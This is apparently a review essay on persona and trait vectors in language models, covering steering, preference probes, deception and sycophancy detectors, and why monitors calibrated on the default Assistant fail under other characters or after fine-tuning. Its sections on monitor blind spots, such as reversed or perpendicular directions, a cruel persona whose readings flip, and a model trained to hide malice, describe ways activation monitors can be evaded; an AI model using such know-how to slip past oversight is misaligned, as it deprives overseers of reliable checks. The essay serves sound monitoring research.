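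Even if the model has no preference for one letter, 50% is a doubtful target. The paper defines sycophancy as agreeing with a user's opinion even when it is wrong. If the opinions in the test are wrong, the best possible score is 0%, and 50% could mean that the model is guessing. Under SAEGA, the difference between the scores for answers A and B stayed near zero at every layer. The model may have had no preference on any question, or strong preferences in opposite directions may have averaged out to zero.

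Other evidence suggests that SAEGA's prompts did more than favor a letter. They made words such as "Yes" and "Agree" less likely and "However" and "But" more likely, as expected if the model were about to disagree. They made Llama and Gemma only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but raised Qwen's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 15%. The evaluation compared the probabilities of fixed answers, so it doesn't show whether the model would flatter less when writing freely.

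The same danger arises when developers use measurements of activations to train a model. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes using classifiers on activations to reward a model for retracting or correcting facts it has invented. The classifiers run on the original model's activations, so the model in training can't earn a reward just by changing its own activations. It could still learn to write text that the classifiers label incorrectly.

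### Matching the whole activation

A search that reproduces an entire activation leaves less room for shortcuts than one that lowers a single projection. Akar (2026) tried this in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, using a vector that makes models answer in German. Answering in German isn't a personality trait, but it is easy to check.

Akar added the vector at four layers, on the formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply, and recorded the resulting activations. Akar then searched for 20 tokens that, when placed after the user's message, would produce nearly the same activations without steering. The score was the squared distance between the two sets of activations, so differences perpendicular to the vector also counted.

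In Gemma-2-2B, steering those tokens produced German on 90% of 30 test prompts, and the text found by the search did so on 86.7%. In three other small models, the text found by the search succeeded on 96.7% to 100%. Mishra and colleagues had argued that a prompt almost never reproduces a steered activation exactly, but an approximate match was evidently enough here. When Akar's search in Gemma targeted a chosen cosine with the vector at the same positions, only 53.3% of the answers were in German. Persona searches also use a cosine, so they may have the same problem, although the two German searches may have aimed for changes of different strengths.

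Texts that match the target activations about equally well can also differ in how often they produce the behavior. Akar searched for a single text that would work on many prompts, and one such text made Gemma produce German on 73.3% of new prompts. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the text into fluent language halfway through the search, the rate rose to 96.7%, but the final distance from the target activations was much the same. Akar calls matching a useful proxy for behavior but not a guarantee of it.

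In the most useful experiment for persona research, Akar measured how each searched text had shifted Gemma's activations on the formatting tokens, averaged the shifts over the 30 prompts, and added the average to the activations with the text removed. Gemma then answered in German 66.7% of the time, and 80% when Akar doubled the shift. The average shift therefore reproduced much of the text's effect, though at its original strength the rate was 20 points lower than with the text. Part of the gap may arise because, when the text is present, the model can also attend to it while generating the answer.

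Researchers could do the same with a persona prompt, first adding its whole average shift and then only the part along the trait vector. If the whole shift made the model cynical but the part along the vector did not, the trait vector would not capture what makes the prompt work.

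## Whether a trait direction holds under other characters and without prompting

Researchers usually extract a trait vector while the model plays its default Assistant character. The prompts might tell it to be assertive or meek, but they don't also tell it to be a pirate or a judge. A monitor built on that vector will have to work in conversations where the model plays other characters, and it will have to detect unprompted deception and flattery.

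### Trait vectors extracted under other characters

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, describes extracting trait vectors again after prompting models to adopt a persona. The vector for a given trait, such as assertiveness, varied materially with the persona, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. They also corresponded to differences in how steering changed behavior and how well probes worked. (A linear probe is a direction fitted to labeled examples, so its score is a projection onto that direction, apart from scale and a constant.) According to the paper, probes and steering vectors may therefore work less well as a model moves away from its Assistant persona, when developers most need a reliable monitor.

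How much worse depends on what the new character does to the reading. Suppose a monitor projects activations onto (1, 0). When the Assistant is meek, its activation is (0, 0), and when it is assertive, (1, 0). An alarm set at 0.5 separates the two. A pirate's meek replies might start at (0.7, 0) because of the accent alone, and assertiveness might move them in a different direction:

| Character | How assertiveness shifts the activation | Reading when meek | Reading when assertive |
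|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Pirate, direction partly turned | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Pirate, direction perpendicular | (0, 1) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Pirate, direction reversed | (−1, 0) | 0.7 | −0.3 |

If the direction is partly turned, the alarm goes off for every pirate, but the assertive pirate still gets a higher reading than the meek one, so a new threshold would fix the problem. If it is perpendicular, no threshold helps. If it is reversed, the alarm goes off only for the meek pirate. Correlations can't reveal a shifted starting point, because adding 0.7 to every reading leaves them unchanged.

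A trait vector also depends on whether it comes from the model's turn or the user's. *I and thou turning the mirror on the machine* compares persona vectors extracted from identical text in each turn. The two were nearly perpendicular in models from several families, and repeated extractions agreed well enough to rule out noise. This fits Beckmann and Butlin's finding that readings on the user's words didn't show which persona had been speaking. Refusal seems to depend on the persona as well. Zhong (2026) argues in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* that treating refusal as a single isolated direction misses this dependence.

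### A direction for what each character wants

Some directions may hold up better. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for one that tracks which tasks a model prefers, whatever character it is playing. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and recorded which one the model chose. The tasks included real user queries, competition math problems and harmful requests. From many such choices, they estimated a utility μ for each task, so that

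P(model chooses A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two tasks with equal utilities are each chosen half the time, and a task whose utility is one unit higher than the other's is chosen 84% of the time.

They then fitted a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the model's activation after it had read only that task. They took the activation at the boundary between the user's turn and the model's, before the model replied. They collected the training data without prompting the model about what to like, so the probe avoids the circularity of vectors built from instructions to show a trait.

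On unseen tasks, the probe's readings correlated with the utilities at 0.874 in Gemma and 0.946 in Qwen. Part of this correlation could come from recognizing topics, since Gemma's utilities are high for math and low for harmful requests. Gilg's earlier write-up, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, tested this by leaving one topic at a time out of the training data. The correlation in Gemma fell only from 0.86 to 0.82, while a probe on a small text encoder, which has no access to Gemma's activations, reached 0.35. In a later comment, gilg_oscar reported that a stronger text encoder nearly matched the base version of Gemma, which had scored 0.63. So the trained model's activations predict a task's utility better than its content alone does, though content predicts a good deal of it.

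The probe also tracked preferences that a prompt had changed. Under prompts such as "You hate cheese", the change in the probe's reading correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often Gemma chose cheese-related tasks. When the prompt and the type of task conflicted, as with a math problem about cheese, the correlation was still 0.86 to 0.88. In the subtlest test, two ten-sentence biographies differed only in whether one sentence expressed a liking or a dislike. The probe picked out the matching task from 50 candidates in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

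These results are more directly relevant to system prompts than the placement of the instruction suggests. In Gemma, the instruction went at the start of the user's message, but Gemma 3 has no separate place for a system prompt.

### The characters it reads less well

For the main test of transfer, Gilg and colleagues had Gemma play six characters with different preferences: a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty. They measured each character's utilities, trained a probe for each character and for the default Assistant, and applied every probe to every other character.

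The clearest case is Kross, whose utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's. A probe that predicted the Assistant's utilities regardless of character would therefore have scored −0.146 on Kross. The Assistant's probe scored 0.243, so it must have captured some information about Kross. In all 42 pairings of a probe with another character, the probe scored above the corresponding baseline.

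The prompt stays the same across all 1,000 test tasks, so these are correlations within a single prompt, which the graded-prompt studies couldn't measure.

A probe can beat the baseline and still be too inaccurate to make a useful monitor. The average correlation across pairings was about 0.44. If readings and utilities are normally distributed, a probe with that correlation puts two random tasks in the right order about 65% of the time. The Assistant's probe would be right 84% of the time on the Assistant and 58% on Kross, which is not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

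For pairings that didn't involve the Assistant, the probe's readings had an average correlation of 0.43 with the preferences of the character Gemma was playing, but 0.67 with those of the character used to train the probe. A probe trained on the mathematician and applied to the strategist will therefore usually match the mathematician's preferences more closely than the strategist's.

An earlier abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* called the representation "largely shared across personas", but the October 2026 version says only that some preference information transfers.

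The result for Kross may also be fragile. In the earlier write-up, the same character was called the sadist, and the Assistant's probe had a negative correlation with his preferences:

| Character in the earlier write-up | Correlation of the Assistant probe's readings with the character's utilities |
|---|---|
| Practical Midwesterner | 0.74 |
| Lover of art who detests math | 0.73 |
| Theatrical villain | 0.38 |
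| Sadist (Damien Kross) | −0.16 |

Gilg and colleagues later used different tasks and read a nearby token, one layer later. If such small changes can move the result from −0.16 to 0.24, we shouldn't rely much on either number. In both versions, though, the probe works worst on the character a safety monitor would most need to read.

The sadist's preferences were still readable, since a probe trained on the villain reached 0.68. With the total fixed at 2,000 training tasks, increasing the number of training characters from one to four raised the average correlation on other characters from 0.49 to 0.71. A developer could therefore improve a monitor by varying the characters in its training data, without collecting more data.

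### Different directions with similar readings

The probes for different characters pointed in very different directions, with an average cosine of 0.09 and a maximum of 0.31. Gilg and colleagues warn against concluding that each character has its own representation, because probes with different weights can give similar readings. Suppose each activation has two entries that are always equal, such as (2, 2). Probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) then give identical readings, even though their cosine is 0. The entries of real activations are also correlated, though not perfectly.

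So a low cosine similarity between a trait's vectors under two personas doesn't prove that either vector fails on the other persona. The workshop paper's steering and probe results are stronger evidence than the differences between its vectors.

Steering transferred between characters much better than reading did. At layer 23 of Gemma, Gilg and colleagues added the Assistant's preference vector on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. At the strongest setting they report, every character chose the task with the added vector almost every time. Even Kross picked helpful tasks over harmful ones. Yoo and colleagues found a similar gap between steering and reading when they used the English Assistant Axis in other languages.

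Good readings don't guarantee good steering. Qwen's preferences were slightly easier to read than Gemma's, but steering Qwen at the layer with the best readings changed the probability of choosing a task by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. The Qwen pilot used ten pairs of tasks per layer, so the estimate is rough, but an effect as large as Gemma's would have been obvious.

Gemma can also choose without the direction. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations, 98% to 99% of the choices stayed the same. Removing a random direction changed more of them, which is surprising because a random direction should matter less than one that can control the choice. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on many other directions, and that removing a random direction disturbs some of them.

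### The same reading can mean different things

The preference direction tracks what the current character wants, which limits its use as a detector of harm. For the default Assistant, harmful requests get lower readings than harmless ones. Gilg and colleagues found that this order reversed when Gemma played Kross and they took the reading at the end of a reply they had supplied. At the end of the user's message, and at both positions in Qwen, the gap shrank toward zero but didn't reverse.

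A monitor calibrated on the Assistant might treat a low reading on the preference direction as a warning. If the model played a character that prefers harmful material, the monitor would flag harmless material and miss the harmful material. The direction would still measure preference, but a low reading would no longer indicate harm.

The effect of steering with the vector also depends on the character. On questions that gave the model nothing to refuse, a judge's rating of how evil Kross sounded rose from 3.14 to 4.9 under positive steering. The Assistant's rating stayed at 1.02, almost the lowest possible, at every steering strength.

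### From prompted characters to other behavior

A deception detector has to work on conversations unlike those used to build it. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tested whether directions from prompted characters can help. They prompted Llama 3.2-3B to play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. All the characters answered ten questions about whether to disclose awkward facts, such as serious risks that a favorable summary leaves out.

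For sycophancy, the researchers used five sycophantic characters, including a flatterer and a yes-man, and five critical ones, including a skeptic and a blunt advisor. Each character answered 12 questions from users who wanted support, such as one who planned to quit a job with no savings. The researchers used the layer-14 activations of the replies to compute a role vector for each character and then the principal components.

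The first component cleanly separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones and the sycophantic characters from the critical ones. The default Assistant was near the harmless group in both cases. This separation is unsurprising, because the researchers chose characters who differed in these ways and told the model how to play them. The more informative test was on five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets that the researchers had not used to build the directions.

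The sycophancy datasets test unprompted behavior better than the deception datasets do. One deception dataset consists of instructed deception and another of role-play, so at least some of the lies in them were also prompted. Three of the sycophancy datasets come from ELEPHANT, a benchmark that checks whether a model's replies to open-ended questions validate users, avoid being direct or accept the user's framing of a problem. The behavior in these datasets is closer to unprompted flattery.

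### What AUROC measures

Mahadik and Skapars score their detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that honest replies tend to score higher than deceptive ones.

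Suppose three deceptive replies score 5, 3 and 1, and three honest ones score 4, 2 and 0. The 5 is higher than all three honest scores, the 3 is higher than two of them, and the 1 is higher than one. The deceptive reply therefore scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67.

If a new kind of conversation added 10 to all six scores, the AUROC would still be 0.67. But an alarm set at 3.5, which had gone off for one deceptive reply and one honest reply, would now go off for all six. So a good AUROC on a new dataset means that the direction still ranks replies well, not that the old threshold still works.

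### How well the persona directions transferred

Mahadik and Skapars first used the directions as detectors without training on the ten datasets. The first component and the difference between the harmful and harmless averages both did better than chance on unseen datasets and were the most consistent. Later components were less reliable.

Mahadik and Skapars next trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. An ordinary probe has a weight for each of the 3,072 numbers in an activation, but the datasets had only 84 to 599 training examples. With so many weights and so few examples, a probe can easily learn something peculiar to its training data, such as a topic or a phrase. They instead gave each probe only the activation's projections onto the first few persona components. Transfer improved for most pairs of datasets, though some probes did worse on the dataset they had been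 trained on.

That pattern follows partly from arithmetic. Mahadik and Skapars label their plotted deception results as using the first component alone. A probe with one input can learn only which end of the scale is deceptive and where to put the threshold. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so every probe that gets the right end has the same AUROC on a given test set, whichever dataset it was trained on. Its gain over ordinary probes will therefore be largest where those transferred badly, and smallest or negative where they already did well, as Mahadik and Skapars found. For deception, the result mainly confirms that the first persona component is a decent detector by itself.

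The improvement might also come from using fewer numbers, whatever they represent. Mahadik and Skapars included two controls for this that didn't use personas, projecting the activations onto either a random subspace or principal components of the dataset's own activations. They emphasize the gains over ordinary probes in the text but show the margin over these controls only in the plots. For the separate deception and sycophancy tests, the random subspace had one dimension, so it would be a weak control for any persona projection that used three.

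The control without personas matters most because a similar approach has worked well elsewhere. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports that projecting onto a small subset of principal components from the training activations let probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct transfer to three unseen deception datasets, where they did nearly as well as probes trained directly on the test data. Persona prompts may be a convenient way to find a useful subspace, but evidently other methods can find one too.

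Small test sets limit the precision of individual results. The sycophancy test sets had 22 to 40 replies, half of them sycophantic. At an AUROC of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.08 with 40 replies and 0.11 with 22. The deception test sets had about 200 replies, which lowers the standard error to 0.04. A consistent pattern across many pairs of datasets is stronger evidence than any single gain, although the pairs aren't independent, because each dataset appears in several of them.

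The researchers also tested Llama 3-8B and describe the results as broadly supportive, but they treat them as secondary evidence because they had developed the characters with the smaller model. In both models, the scores come from finished replies, so comparing them with a classifier that sees only the text would show how much the activations add.

### Two clusters of sycophancy

Ordinary probes transferred fairly unevenly between the deception datasets, with no clear grouping. The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, and a probe trained on one dataset worked very well within its cluster but poorly on datasets in the other cluster.

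One explanation is that "sycophancy" covers several behaviors. Agreeing with a false claim and comforting someone who has behaved badly both please the user, but a model may do one without the other. Another is that the clusters reflect how people made the datasets. Three of the five datasets come from the same benchmark, so they may share a format or style of question. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the clusters correspond to distinct states in the model or result from how they constructed the axis.

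Projecting onto the persona components improved transfer between the clusters. If the clusters are different behaviors, there is a simple reason why it might. Suppose agreement shifts an activation by (2, 0) and praise shifts it by (0, 2), with random variation of standard deviation 1 in each number. A flatterer or yes-man would probably do both, so the persona direction would lie halfway between the two. The resulting AUROCs would be:

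| Direction | Detecting agreement | Detecting praise |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on agreement, (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Trained on praise, (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| From characters who do both, (1, 1) | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The broad direction does worse than a specialized direction on that direction's own task, but far better on the other task. The broad direction is usually the better choice for a monitor that must catch kinds of flattery its designers didn't anticipate.

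Mahadik and Skapars also combined the deceptive and sycophantic characters into one harmful group and the honest and critical ones into one harmless group. Probes using the combined components outperformed ordinary probes on many pairs of datasets, including pairs that crossed between deception and sycophancy. The gains were largest where ordinary probes had transferred badly. However, a developer couldn't tell from a high score on a combined direction whether the model had lied or merely flattered the user.

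### Characters trained into a model

Training can also give a model a character that persists without a prompt. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, found that in a Qwen2.5-14B model fine-tuned to have an evil character, replies with larger projections on the evil vector also got higher evil ratings from a judge. They describe this evidence as correlational, and they computed the projections from the replies themselves, not before the model wrote them.

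An experiment in *Persona vectors* suggests that training can move a model along the same direction as a prompt. Anthropic's researchers added a trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning on data that would otherwise have instilled the trait. The models largely kept their good behavior afterward, apparently because the added vector removed the pressure to change in that direction.

The evidence on preferences is mixed. Gilg and colleagues tested eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained to have characters such as sarcastic, poetic or loving. A probe trained on the ordinary model predicted every version's preferences better than the baseline did when they used the best of five layers. One version was trained to hide malice in apparently helpful advice. Its preferences had a correlation of −0.14 with the ordinary model's, and the probe predicted them with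 a correlation of 0.25. These numbers are close to those for the prompted Kross.

The default Assistant's probe failed in Qwen-3.5-122B when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned the model to be a sadist. Its correlation with the sadist's preferences was −0.10. A probe trained on the sadist reached 0.71 on the sadist's preferences but only 0.05 on the Assistant's. Correlations for prompted characters were 0.4 to 0.7, so Gilg and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may install a partly separate structure of preferences.

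Fine-tuning may not explain this contrast, because the range of 0.4 to 0.7 comes from a different model, Gemma, and mostly from milder characters. The closest prompted equivalent, Kross, reached only 0.24. The sadist's preferences were also roughly the reverse of the Assistant's, so even −0.10 might have exceeded the baseline that Gilg and colleagues used for prompted characters. Prompting the original Qwen to be the same sadist and applying the same probe would show whether the fine-tuning was responsible.

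There is other evidence that training a character into a model can change it more deeply than role-playing does. *When role playing do models believe what they say* compares role-playing models with models trained on harmful advice. When a user challenged a role-playing model about the luminiferous aether, a discarded idea in physics, it admitted that the subject was beyond its understanding. The models trained on harmful advice stood by their false or harmful claims about half the time. Their training also broadly changed how they represented truth internally. A probe for lying calibrated before such training could therefore be wrong afterward, because the model would represent some false claims differently.

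### What a monitor calibrated on the Assistant can read

A monitor is most reliable when it compares replies from the default Assistant in conversations like those used for calibration. If the system prompt assigns a mild character, comparing two of that character's replies will probably still be informative, but the old threshold may not be. Running neutral questions under the new prompt would give a new baseline. This would correct for a pirate character whose readings all start at 0.7, but not for one whose assertiveness moves the activations in another direction. To detect that, the developer also needs examples of the character showing the trait and not showing it.

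Users can change the character during a conversation, when nobody is there to recalibrate. Even if the Assistant Axis shows the change, a low evil reading from the new character shouldn't count as evidence that its replies are safe. The reading may be low because the character isn't evil or because its evil lies along a different direction, and the projection alone isn't enough to determine which.

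After fine-tuning a model, the developer should recalibrate even if the system prompt stays the same. This means repeating the extraction in the new model and checking both the old and new vectors against its behavior. If the old vector no longer ranks replies correctly, an unchanged reading after fine-tuning is not evidence that the model's character stayed the same.
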